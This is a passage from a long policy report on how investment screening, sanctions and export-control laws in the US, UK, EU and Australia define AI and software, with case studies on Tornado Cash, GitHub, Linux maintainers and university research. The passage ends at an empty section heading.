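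Open-weight developers are worse off under this rule than under export law. Publishing a model takes it outside the EAR, but the investment tests have no equivalent exclusion, so a Chinese laboratory that publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is as closed to American investors as one that keeps its weights secret. Academics fare better than under export law because the rule covers investments such as share purchases and joint ventures, so an American professor can write a paper with the Wuhan company's scientists without triggering it.

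### What the COINS Act adds

The 2025 rule rests on emergency powers. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gives the programme its own statutory basis. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the Act largely keeps the existing bans and notification duties but extends them to more countries and industries. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) lists the new countries as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela "under the Maduro regime".

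Congress added two technologies, high-performance computing (including supercomputing) and hypersonic systems. The larger change may be the power to add more. The Treasury Secretary can set technical parameters for the listed technologies and create new categories, as Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) describes. The Secretary must also keep the definitions under review. Officials can therefore raise the 10^23 threshold as training gets cheaper, or lower it, and can cover an entire new industry without going back to Congress.

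Unlike BIS, the Treasury has to give notice and take comments before it does any of this. The Act provides for feedback to investors who are unsure about a deal, which would help with companies like the one in Chengdu. It also gives officials a process for finding deals that investors failed to report.

The Act takes effect only through new regulations, which the Treasury must issue by 13 March 2027, and until then investors follow the 2025 rule. One clause directs the Treasury to "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the existing requirements where necessary. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) interprets this as leaving the Treasury flexibility over how to reconcile the Act with the rule, so the AI tests could stay the same word for word or change substantially.

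### The British definition

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021, unlike the American outbound rule, covers purchases of domestic companies. It applies to buyers of every nationality, including British ones. Anyone acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company that does certain kinds of work in one of 17 sectors must notify the government and wait for approval, without which the deal is void.

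Eight of the 17 sectors are technologies: AI, robotics, quantum technology, synthetic biology, advanced materials, computer hardware, cryptographic authentication and space. Five are infrastructure: energy, transport, communications, data and civil nuclear power. The other four are defence; military and dual-use goods; suppliers to the government; and suppliers to the emergency services.

When the government first consulted on the sectors in November 2020, its draft covered AI much more broadly. Investors complained that this would catch a huge number of ordinary businesses, and in March 2021 ministers narrowed it to three purposes. That version took effect in January 2022 and still applies.

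It begins with a broad idea of AI, as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, to interpret the data in a way that approximates "cognitive abilities", and to make recommendations, predictions or decisions. Cognitive abilities include reasoning, learning, planning and even "organisation". But a company falls within the sector only if it researches AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use it, for at least one of these purposes:

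- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cybersecurity

There is no compute threshold. If the three Chinese companies were British, and somebody wanted to buy them, they would come out in almost the reverse order:

| Company | American investing in it, if it is Chinese | Buyer taking it over, if it is British |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot, just over 10^23 operations | Must notify the Treasury afterwards | Probably no duty to notify under the AI heading |
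| Protein model for washing-powder enzymes, 2 × 10^24 operations | May not invest | Probably none under the AI heading, though the synthetic biology heading might apply |
| X-ray reader built on an open-weight model | Depends on whose training counts | Probably must notify and wait, because the software identifies objects |

The British definition covers AI used to identify "events", which is a very broad purpose. Both a bank's fraud detector and a microphone that listens for leaking pipes identify events. Yet the owner of a general-purpose chatbot trained with a great deal of computing power could argue that it has none of the definition's three purposes. That argument would be weaker today than in 2021, because the leading chatbots are now good at finding software flaws and their developers often sell them for that use. The definition fitted the AI products that worried officials in 2021,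 such as facial recognition, but it fits newer general-purpose systems less well.

### Redrawing it

In July 2025 the UK Government proposed a new definition in its consultation paper, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025). It promised that the definition would no longer cover companies that use off-the-shelf AI in their internal work. The draft dropped the three purposes and instead placed a company within the sector if it met either of two conditions.

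Condition A covered developing, producing or modifying goods, software or technology that use an AI system, or commissioning someone else to do so. This condition applied if the AI system was not available to consumers, or if the company intended to create an AI system, make one more capable, change what it could do or speed it up. Condition B covered testing AI systems for safety or security, for disinformation, or for capabilities that could put people at risk.

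This was meant to be narrower, and it was for a company that only uses a consumer chatbot. But suppose a chain of bakeries pays a contractor to write software that predicts how many loaves each shop will sell, and the contractor builds it on an AI service sold only to businesses. The chain has commissioned software that uses an AI system "not available to consumers", so anyone buying the chain would have had to notify the government and wait. Under the 2021 text the chain is probably outside the sector, unless the sale of a loaf counts as an event.

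Condition B also covered people who work on AI safety. The draft defined safety to include harm from "unintended outputs, behaviours, biases, or failures", so a five-person firm that checks recruitment software for bias would have needed clearance before it could be sold. There is a reasonable case for screening firms that test leading models for dangerous abilities, because they learn how to bring those abilities out, but a bias auditor doesn't gain that knowledge.

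The consultation drew 41 responses, 25 of them on AI. Most welcomed the aim, but some respondents thought the draft would still catch routine business. They suggested compute thresholds, a test of whether a change to an AI system was significant, and limiting Condition B to sensitive work such as safety tests of the most advanced models.

Ministers accepted much of this in March 2026. According to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), they will exclude routine business use of AI, use of licensed third-party AI, and some modifications and tests that companies carry out when deploying AI. Condition A will cover companies that create or modify the AI systems themselves, and ministers will reconsider which kinds of testing belong in Condition B. They did not adopt compute thresholds.

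The bakeries should therefore not be covered. The X-ray company may be, because it does modify the model, depending on which modifications ministers exclude. The British drafters face the question of how much a company has to change somebody else's model before it becomes an AI developer, which the Treasury's word "develop" also leaves open.

Ministers need secondary legislation to make the change. In late September 2026, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, still described the revised sectors as waiting for that legislation. The government changed in July, and the unit that runs the screening moved from the Cabinet Office to a business department, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

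### What the British figures show

The British government publishes annual statistics, so it is possible to see what happens to the deals that its categories catch. These are the main figures for April 2025 to March 2026, from the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026):

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| Notifications reviewed | 1,220 |
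| Deals called in for a detailed review | 60 |
| Final orders (conditions or a ban) | 9 |
| Deals blocked | 1 |

The blocked deal was a joint venture that might have transferred a British company's graphene know-how to China. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that 1,135 of the notifications were compulsory, that six of the 60 called-in deals had never been notified, and that only five of the nine final orders came from notified deals.

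The Cabinet Office's summary has no separate figure for AI, but AI accounted for at most roughly 260 of the 1,279 notifications that officials accepted or rejected, and possibly far fewer. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) shows that the three most common sectors were defence, military and dual-use, and critical suppliers to government, the last with 20 per cent of those notifications. Officials called in at least one AI deal, since synthetic biology was the only sector with none. AI was the fifth most common sector for call-ins the year before, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report on the UK National Security*. Clifford Chance does not list AI among the sectors for the year's final orders.

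Any screening law will collect far more deals than it stops, because officials find the dangerous deals by looking through the harmless ones. The low number of orders therefore doesn't show that nearly all this filing was wasted. Goodwin suggests that the regime may be overinclusive, but also that there may be few orders because buyers have become reluctant to attempt risky deals. Nine orders are also too few to show much about one sector. If a tenth of all risky deals involved AI, there would still be about a 39 per cent chance that none of the nine orders did.

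The better evidence of over-capture is the government's own estimate, in the 2025 consultation, that excluding companies that merely license somebody else's AI would save between one and ten notifications a year. That number is small, but the estimate leaves out buyers who paid lawyers to work out that they didn't need to file, and companies like the X-ray maker, which develop their own technology but threaten nobody.

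The delay matters more to a small company than filling in the form. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) estimates that a straightforward deal now takes about two months to clear, because officials need 11 working days on average to accept a filing and then use almost all of the 30 working days they have to review it. A university spin-out that is running out of cash may not be able to wait that long. UK-linked buyers made 72 per cent of the accepted notifications. Screening them has some basis, since five of the nine final orders also involved UK-linked buyers, and a British fund can have foreign money behind it.

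Some buyers overlook the duty to get approval. Officials identified 42 possible cases of buyers completing a deal without it. They fined none of the buyers but asked for assurances that it would not happen again.

### How CFIUS borrows export lists

The rules that determine which foreign investors must file with CFIUS, the American committee that screens inbound investment, do not define AI. They depend on "critical technologies", which the Treasury defines mostly by reference to export control lists. Roughly, a foreign investor has to file before closing if the American company works on a critical technology that it would need an export licence to send to that investor, and the investor would get control, a board seat or access to technical secrets.

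In December 2024, BIS added an export control entry for machines that make peptides automatically, which also changed who must file with CFIUS. Suppose a fund in Singapore wants 10 per cent of the shares and a board seat in a Boston company that makes such a machine. Before the entry, the company could have shipped the machine to Singapore without a licence, so the fund had no duty to file. A shipment there would now ordinarily need a licence, because the Australia Group had agreed to the control and Singapore is not a member. The fund must therefore file, although neither CFIUS nor the Treasury changed its rules.

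A German fund making the same offer would not have to file, because Germany is a member of the Australia Group. But the licence question also applies to anyone who holds 25 per cent or more of the investor, so the fund would have to file if a Chinese company owned 30 per cent of it.

The Treasury has a sound reason to borrow the export control list. If a foreign company can't buy a machine without a licence, it shouldn't be able to get the designs by buying the manufacturer. Borrowing the list also saves the Treasury from maintaining its own. The drawback is that officials at BIS, who are thinking about shipments, also decide which start-ups will find it harder to raise foreign money, and the start-ups may not find out until an investor's lawyer tells them. The Treasury has reduced this problem by exempting companies whose technology qualifies for certain licence exceptions, including the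 one for most commercial encryption. Without the exemption, many software companies would count as makers of critical technologies just because their products encrypt messages.

The Treasury's definition borrows whatever BIS controls under Section 1758, the provision on emerging and foundational technologies, so even an informal BIS action might affect investment screening. Lutnick cited Section 1758 in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic. A foreign investor who took a seat on Anthropic's board while the letter was in force might therefore have had to file with CFIUS, even if the investor had never seen the letter, which was private. A lawyer could answer that the letter was not a proper Section 1758 control, because officials had skipped the steps that should come before such a control.

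BIS never enforced the entry for model weights, but the Treasury's definition refers to the Commerce Control List, whether or not BIS enforces it. An investor in a developer of very large closed models therefore had to consider whether the unenforced export rule could still require a filing.

### The European Union

The European Union leaves screening to its member states. A 2019 regulation lets them consider a deal's effect on critical technologies, including AI, but doesn't require any country to screen. Under a revised regulation, which EU negotiators agreed in December 2025, every member state will have to screen foreign investment in a common minimum set of sectors, including AI. The law firm Paul, Weiss says it comes into force in January 2028. The change will matter most in countries that have screened little or nothing. National officials will still decide case by case whether, say,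 a Portuguese company that fine-tunes an open-weight model is an AI company, so results could still differ between countries.

The American outbound category defined AI broadly but applied narrower tests. Its thresholds are fixed, so it grows whenever training gets cheaper. It binds American investors, which deprives Chinese start-ups and open-weight laboratories of their money. CFIUS's category grows with each new entry in the export controls, though exemptions for some licence exceptions limit it. Britain's category binds buyers of companies that do fairly ordinary work with AI. Public consultation narrowed it before it took effect, and may do so again if ministers pass the legislation they have promised.

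## Sanctions on software and the effect on open-source projects

The American rule on investing in China rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that also supports most US sanctions. IEEPA gives the President power over foreigners' "property" but does not define any technologies. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, decides what counts as property, and in 2022 it applied the term to software that nobody could switch off. Sanctions have also led American companies and volunteers to cut off programmers whom OFAC never named.

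### Property, interest and services

Before using IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* then lets him block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Blocked property still belongs to its owner, but nobody under American jurisdiction may deal in it. Congress left the President to define "property" and "interest", and OFAC's definition of property includes bullion, bank deposits, patents, "services of any nature whatsoever" and "contracts of any nature whatsoever".

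Usually an executive order describes some conduct or a part of a foreign economy, and OFAC adds people and organisations that fit the description to its list of Specially Designated Nationals. Americans may not give money, goods or services to a listed party, or to a company that falls under OFAC's 50 per cent ownership rule, or accept any from them. The ban covers all goods and services, so repairing a listed company's website is as illegal as selling it advanced chips. OFAC can also fine people who did not know they were dealing with a listed party.

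In 1988 Congress exempted informational materials from IEEPA, and in 1994 it widened the exemption. Under IEEPA, the President may not regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of information in any format. The statute gives publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds as examples. Exports, but not imports, lose the exemption if certain export controls apply to them. The statute still identifies those controls by sections of a law that Congress repealed in 2018, which makes this limit harder to apply to software.

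OFAC reads the exemption for informational materials as protecting only finished works. An American may download a program that an Iranian has published, but may need a licence to help write the next version, because that help could be a service to Iran. Publishing code generally takes it outside the EAR, but sanctions restrict dealings with people, so programmers can violate them by working together even on public code.

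### How Tornado Cash works

Ethereum is a ledger, maintained by many independent computers, that records payments in a cryptocurrency called Ether. Anyone can see every payment between addresses. The addresses carry no names, but someone who links an address to a person can trace that person's other payments. Tyler Almeida, one of the users who later sued the Treasury, wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the money to him.

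Tornado Cash hides the link between a deposit and its withdrawal with "smart contracts", programs stored on the ledger that run when somebody sends them a request. Judge Don Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) explains the process. Suppose a donor sends 100 Ether to a pool that accepts only deposits of that size. She receives a password and later uses it to withdraw 100 Ether to a new address. If she is the only depositor, anyone can see that the money is hers. If five people have each deposited 100 Ether, an observer can't tell which of them made the withdrawal, and tracing becomes much harder with thousands of users.

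A new address has no money to pay Ethereum's transaction fee for a withdrawal, and sending it some from the old address would reveal the connection between the two. Users can choose to have a third party, called a relayer, pay the fee in return for a cut of the withdrawal.

Programmers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019. In 2020 they permanently gave up their power to change or remove its pools, in a procedure that more than 1,100 users joined. Other parts, such as the register of relayers, stayed under human control. Holders of the TORN token could vote on some new features, but not on changes to the pools.

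### The listing and the missing code

On 8 August 2022 OFAC (2022) listed Tornado Cash as an entity, together with its website and a series of Ethereum addresses. This was the first time OFAC had listed a software protocol that was not an organisation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022).

The Treasury justified the sanctions in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) by saying that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. The three thefts it named add up to about $559 million, or 8 per cent of the $7 billion. The rest probably included a lot of lawful money, since Willett reports that criminals accounted for nearly a quarter of what mixers received in 2022.

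Even so, the Treasury had a serious reason to act against the whole service. North Korea sent more than 65 per cent of its stolen cryptocurrency through mixers in 2021, up from 21 per cent in 2019, and used the proceeds to pay for missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Listing the hackers' addresses one at a time does little because they can create new ones for free. A mixer hides thieves among its other users, so sanctions that scare off lawful Americans make it less useful to North Korea, but they do this by taking privacy from people like Almeida.

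GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, responded to the listing by removing the main copy of the Tornado Cash source code and the accounts of its primary developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that OFAC had not listed any of those developers by name. The EFF also represented a computer science professor who wanted to keep the code available for study.

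GitHub had some legal reason for caution, because the Treasury had banned services "to, or for the benefit of" a blocked party, and hosting the Tornado Cash project's account could have been such a service. GitHub had much less reason to suspend individual programmers. Removing the source code was also hard to justify, given the exemption for informational materials and court rulings that treat source code as speech.

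OFAC cleared up part of this on 13 September, with guidance it could have published 36 days earlier, on the day of the listing. The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code* quotes the guidance, which allowed Americans to copy the code, put it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, "absent additional facts". Americans still could not use the pools without a licence, but OFAC said it would look favourably on requests from people whose money was stuck there. GitHub restored the code as read-only later that month.

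### Can the Treasury block something that nobody owns?

Almeida and five other users sued. Judge Robert Pitman ruled for the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Dept. of Treasury* (2023), but the Fifth Circuit reversed his decision in November 2024. Unlike Legion LegalTech, which challenged the letter to Anthropic, the users could rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to OFAC's listings but not to BIS's export controls.

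IEEPA does not define property, so Willett looked at dictionaries from around 1977 and at Supreme Court cases. In all of them, property meant something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, and the sanctions didn't stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money, since anyone with a valid password can withdraw.

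The Treasury then relied on OFAC's definition, with its "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett answered that everything else on that list is something people can own, so these phrases should mean ownable things too. He also rejected the Treasury's more specific arguments:

- **Contracts.** The Treasury argued that the pools were a standing offer to anyone who wanted to use them. Pitman had agreed and compared them to a vending machine. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can change what it sells or unplug it. A contract needs two parties, and a person who uses the pools has only software on the other side.
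- **Services.** A service involves human effort. Willett considered the pools to be tools that people can use to provide a service, and not services themselves.
- **Profits.** The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash earned money from the pools, much as an inventor earns money from a patent. But the fees came through the register of relayers, which people could still change, and the Treasury had no evidence that any foreigner had collected them.

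The judges ruled narrowly, without deciding whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list or had an "interest" in the software. They also did not rule on free speech, because the users did not appeal Pitman's ruling against them on that issue.

This reasoning would do little for most open-source projects. Their developers usually hold copyright in the code, and OFAC's definition of property includes copyrights. They can also change or delete the copy in their own repository. The ruling therefore protects software best when its developers have given up all control over it, including the power to stop criminals from using it. Willett acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology beyond OFAC's reach has real downsides, but said that Congress would have to deal with them.

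Back in Pitman's court, the Treasury asked him to limit the judgment to the unchangeable pools, send the matter back to OFAC or pause the case so that OFAC could remove the listing itself, according to the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for decentralised finance. OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues". Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was still "deeply concerned" about North Korean hacking.

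Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* explains that the Treasury argued the case was moot because the delisting had already given the users everything they could win. The users wanted a judgment that would stop OFAC from listing Tornado Cash again, and in April Pitman gave them one. He declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The gun-file case had ended the other way, but in that case the State Department had lost its power over the files.

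### The criminal cases

American prosecutors charged the Tornado Cash developers Storm and Semenov in August 2023, and the prosecutions do not depend on whether OFAC could lawfully list the software. The sanctions charge concerns dealings with the Lazarus Group, which OFAC had listed in 2019, so Storm could in theory be guilty even though the listing of Tornado Cash was unlawful. OFAC also listed Semenov personally, and he stayed on the list after the software was removed.

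In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, as Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* explains. Prosecutors want to retry him on both, and the judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Those two charges carry up to 40 years in prison.

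Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. His lawyers cite a Supreme Court ruling that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. That was a civil copyright case, so it does not determine what prosecutors must prove about Storm's intent. Storm also complains of a double standard, because Chainalysis, the company that helped the government trace the money, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

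A Dutch court sentenced Pertsev in May 2024 to 64 months in prison for facilitating $1.2 billion of money laundering, and he appealed, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*. His case also depends partly on how much control the developers had. Prosecutors say that most users reached the pools through a website that the developers could change. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal*, which relies on one attendee's recollection of the hearing, reports the defence's reply that the evidence for this was only 123 records from a single relayer over one week. Even if the prosecutors are right, users could have bypassed the website, so changing it would have hindered criminals without stopping them.

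### GitHub's restrictions in 2019

GitHub had already faced sanctions on a much larger scale. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Crimea, Iran and Syria, all then under broad US embargoes. Users there lost their private repositories and paid services but could still use public repositories. Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old programmer in Crimea whom OFAC had not accused of anything, also lost the website he hosted on GitHub.

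Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, said that the company had tried to do no more than the law required. This was mostly true of the paid accounts, since an American company generally needs a licence to sell hosting to someone in Iran. Leaving public repositories open fitted the exemption for informational materials. OFAC also allowed Americans to provide some free communication services to Iranians, but GitHub had to guess whether these included free private code storage, and it guessed that they did not.

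GitHub made some decisions that the sanctions did not spell out. It did not warn users because it believed that the law did not allow it to. A warning might have let them move their private work elsewhere. GitHub also had to infer where people lived, partly from their internet connections, and asked users it had flagged by mistake to prove that they lived somewhere else.

In January 2021 Friedman announced that OFAC had given GitHub a licence to offer all its services in Iran, including private repositories and paid accounts. He said the company had spent two years arguing that this would advance free speech and the flow of information. The licence shows that officials saw little danger in ordinary programmers using the site. It does not prove that every earlier restriction was necessary, because companies also seek licences to remove doubt. A small code-hosting service with the same doubts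 could probably not afford two years of lawyers, and would find it easier to keep blocking Iranians.

### The Linux maintainers

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's web servers and, through Android, most of its smartphones. Anyone may propose a change, and "maintainers" review the changes to their part of the code. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, removed about a dozen people with Russian ties from the file that lists the maintainers. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return with "sufficient documentation", but did not specify what that documentation was.

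Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the removal of the maintainers. He said that the requirements were not only American and that, as a Finn, he would not support Russian aggression. The removed maintainers could not tell from his comments whether they had lost their positions because of the law, their employers or their nationality.

A few days later James Bottomley, another senior developer, apologised for how the project had handled the matter and explained the rule. It applied to people whose employer was on OFAC's list, was subject to a sanctions programme, or belonged to a listed company. He hoped that removing them from the file would satisfy the Treasury and let the project keep the code they had already written.

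Working with maintainers employed by listed companies carried a real legal risk. If such a maintainer reviews an American's code as part of his job, the American accepts a service from the company. An American who helps to improve the maintainer's own code may be providing a service to the company. The exemption for informational materials covers the published kernel more clearly than this collaboration. In January 2025 the Linux Foundation gave open-source developers similar advice, saying that only receiving an unsolicited patch is much safer than working on it with a listed party.

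The United States had no embargo on Russia as a whole, and its sanctions did not bar people from maintaining software merely for being Russian. Someone who worked for a company not on the sanctions list, or for nobody, could go on reviewing code. The project chose, as its own precaution, to ask such people for documents and to remove people before explaining why. Removing names from the file may also have done too little, since a maintainer who loses his title can still exchange code by e-mail with the same Americans.

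### The technology sector of Russia

Many Russian programmers work for companies that OFAC can list simply because of their industry. Executive Order 14024, which President Biden signed in April 2021, lets the Treasury block anyone who operates or has operated in "the technology sector" of the Russian economy. The order does not define the sector. Taken literally, the phrase could cover a chip factory, a web designer and a mobile phone repair shop.

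OFAC has therefore shown what the phrase means mainly through the names it chooses:

| Date | Listed for operating in the technology sector |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Six companies that OFAC said supported Russian intelligence services, including the cybersecurity company Positive Technologies |
| March 2022 | Companies including the chipmaker Mikron and the supercomputer maker T-Platforms |
| June 2024 | Twelve executives of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, but not the company or its chief executive |
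| November 2024 | Companies including Nornickel Sfera |

Working in the sector does not break American law, and nobody's property is blocked just because they work there. An American programmer can therefore check whether a Russian colleague's employer is on the sanctions list and, if it is not, who owns the employer. This makes the category much less harmful to outsiders than a licence requirement for all "technology" would be.

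The breadth is still useful to the Treasury because OFAC does not have to prove that a company sold chips to the army or helped to hack anyone, only that it works in the sector. Evidence about military customers is often secret, and a company that loses one contract can pick up another under a different name. A precise definition would also let Russian suppliers reorganise to stay outside it, much as Nvidia designed chips just below BIS's limits.

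This flexibility makes the Treasury's sanctions less predictable for everyone else. A Russian company that builds free software cannot show in advance that it falls outside the sector. Open-source projects therefore have a reason to keep their distance from any Russian technology company, since OFAC could list it next month. When Biden amended the order in December 2023, foreign banks that handled significant transactions for companies listed as part of the sector also risked sanctions, even if the bank was in Turkey and no dollars changed hands.

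Sanctions on software grew when OFAC read "property" to cover code without an owner, and when the President let it choose targets from a whole sector. They captured lawful users of Tornado Cash. They also affected GitHub users in embargoed regions and Linux maintainers, whom companies and volunteers cut off partly out of caution. OFAC narrowed these effects with its guidance on publishing code and its licence for GitHub. A court narrowed the category itself in the Tornado Cash case, but no court has done so for the chip controls or the letter to Anthropic.

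## University research: Australia's 2024 law and US practice

Until 2024, an Australian professor needed a permit to e-mail the design of a listed sensor to an engineer in Malaysia, but not to give it to a Malaysian student in her own laboratory. That year Parliament created Australia's first equivalent of the American deemed export rule, after months of argument about how much ordinary research it would cover.

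The gap was a weakness because a foreign army can send a student as easily as it can receive an e-mail. The government also had a diplomatic reason to close it, since AUKUS, the 2021 security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, depends on sharing military technology. *A missed opportunity* (Walker-Munro, 2024) describes a reform agenda meant to align Australian controls with American ones so that the partners could trade without licences.

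### Three new offences

Australia's control list is the Defence and Strategic Goods List. Part 1 covers military items and Part 2 covers dual-use items, in ten categories that include computers, sensors and lasers. It mostly follows the lists of four international regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Parliament of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* (2024) put no new technology on the list. It restricted more ways of sharing what was already there:

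| Section | What now needs a permit | Which items |
|---|---|---|
| 10A | Supplying technology to a foreign person inside Australia | The whole list |
| 10B | Passing on, outside Australia, items that needed permission to leave it | Military items except firearms, and the more sensitive dual-use items |
| 10C | Helping a foreign person abroad, for example by training them, if the helper is Australian | Military items |

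Section 10B can apply to people who have never been to Australia. If a laboratory in Chile receives a guidance system design from Australia under a permit, and an engineer there gives a copy to a visitor from Peru, the engineer may have broken Australian law.

Each offence carries up to 10 years in prison, a fine of 2,500 penalty units, or both. At the rate in force in late 2024, the maximum fine was A$825,000, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Fundamental Research & Nationality* (2024). The Act took effect on 1 September 2024, but the new offences did not apply until 1 March 2025.

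Parliament exempted most supplies to British and American citizens, permanent residents, companies and governments, as long as they receive the technology in one of the three AUKUS countries. The minister can exclude particular items from the exemption. Exporters had previously needed about 900 permits a year for the two countries, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Higher Education and Research Deep Dive* (2024). They used the exemption more than 1,200 times in its first 13 months, according to the department's *Hear from the Regulator* (2025).

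Section 10A also exempts citizens and permanent residents of countries on a Foreign Country List, which at the end of 2024 had 31 members, including Japan, Germany and India but not China, Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil. The exemption applies only inside Australia. An Indian doctoral student can therefore see controlled designs in Melbourne, but her supervisor may need a permit to email them to her while she is home in Delhi for the summer.

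### What the universities said

Universities had some reason to distrust the Department of Defence, which runs the permit system. In 2017 it had given researchers broad trial permits to discuss cryptography abroad, then let them expire. iTnews' *Defence dumped unrestricted crypto research permits without warning* describes how Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer at the University of Melbourne, went from a permit covering every country not under sanctions to one covering only Canada, the UK and Belgium. The Department replied that it had not cancelled any university's permits. It also asked for power to stop the supply of any technology to a foreign research partner, whether or not the technology was defence-related, according to SBS News' *Universities Australia slams Defence proposal for new powers*. An independent review of the law did not support the request, and the Group of Eight, which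 represents the leading research universities, called the result "a win for common sense" (iTnews' *Australian university chiefs applaud restraint in Defence trade controls review*).

The 2023 draft revived the argument. Universities Australia's *Submission on Amendments to the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012*, dated 17 November 2023, complained that the sector had too little time and asked for a parliamentary inquiry. The government introduced the bill 13 days later, and the Senate sent it to a committee the same day. Universities Australia, which speaks for the whole sector, supported AUKUS but said it must not come at the expense of work with other countries.

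The two national academies for science and technology, AAS and ATSE, asked the government to clarify how the law would treat international students and to pay for the secure facilities universities would need. In their dissenting report, the Australian Greens objected that the bill would ease exchanges with two countries while raising "fresh barriers" with the rest of the world.

The universities' main gain was the exception for fundamental research. The 2021 version of the control list had exempted only basic research "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", which leaves out most engineering. The Senate Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Legislation Committee's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2023 [Provisions]* (2024) recommended putting a definition in the bill itself instead of in later regulations, and Parliament did so. The Act exempts technology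 produced in the course of, or for the purposes of, "basic or applied research" that meets two conditions:

- The results "are intended for public disclosure, or would ordinarily be published or shared broadly".
- Nobody has restricted their disclosure on security or defence grounds, whether Australia's or another country's.

This exception covers the older offence of sending technology abroad as well as the new offences, so a university that publishes its applied research can share unpublished results with foreign colleagues more freely than it could before the Act.

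### A Malaysian student and an infrared sensor

Suppose a doctoral student from Malaysia joins a Melbourne group developing an infrared detector to spot bushfires from the air. The detector matches an entry under sensors and lasers. The student is not a permanent resident of Australia or of an exempt country, and she has no security clearance. Her supervisor wants to teach her the group's unpublished method for making the detector.

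At first, the group plans to publish everything and no sponsor can stop it. The work is applied research, the results are meant for the public, and nobody has restricted them for security reasons. The method is therefore not controlled technology. The supervisor needs no permit and does not have to keep records of what he teaches her. He can also e-mail her the data while she is in Kuala Lumpur.

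If a manufacturer has lent the research group controlled blueprints, the exception doesn't cover them because the group did not produce them. In an example in the Australian Department of Defence's *Can I supply DSGL technology to a non-exempt foreign person within Australia* (2024), a supervisor needs a permit to share such blueprints with a doctoral student from a country that is not exempt.

The other part is software. Parliament included software in its definition of controlled technology but limited the research exception to technology in the narrower sense of technical information. Read literally, the exception does not protect the group's unpublished image-processing program if the program matches a software entry. Publishing the program would normally solve the problem.

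In the second year, the Department of Defence offers funding under a contract that lets it withhold results on security grounds. The research no longer meets the second condition, probably even if the Department never uses that right. In its own examples, the Department excludes a radar project because the sponsor must approve publication. Teaching the student anything new about making the detector is now an offence without a permit. The group can probably still share its first-year work without one, since no restriction applied at the time.

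The result is less clear if the sponsor is a mining company that wants to protect its profits. The second condition covers only security restrictions, so a commercial restriction does not breach it. But if the company intends to keep the results secret, the research fails the first condition because they are not meant for publication. If the company can only delay publication while it files a patent, the group could argue that it still meets both conditions. The Department takes a stricter view. It told researchers in 2024 that the exemption does not apply while any restriction on publishing, even a temporary one, is in force.

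In places, the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls (DEC) Guidance and Examples* (2024) mistakenly joins the two conditions with "or", although the Act requires both. A supervisor who relied on that wording might think that an intention to publish was enough, whatever the contract said, and could get into trouble.

He can apply for a permit covering the whole project. The Australian Department of Defence says it generally decides simple applications in 15 days and complex ones in 45 (*Defence Export Controls*, 2026). He could also ask the sponsor to drop the clause, or keep the student away from the restricted work. The law punishes the supplier, not the recipient, so the student risks no prosecution for learning the method, but she may lose her thesis project. If she were from India, she could continue the work without a permit.

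### Permits and refusals since 2025

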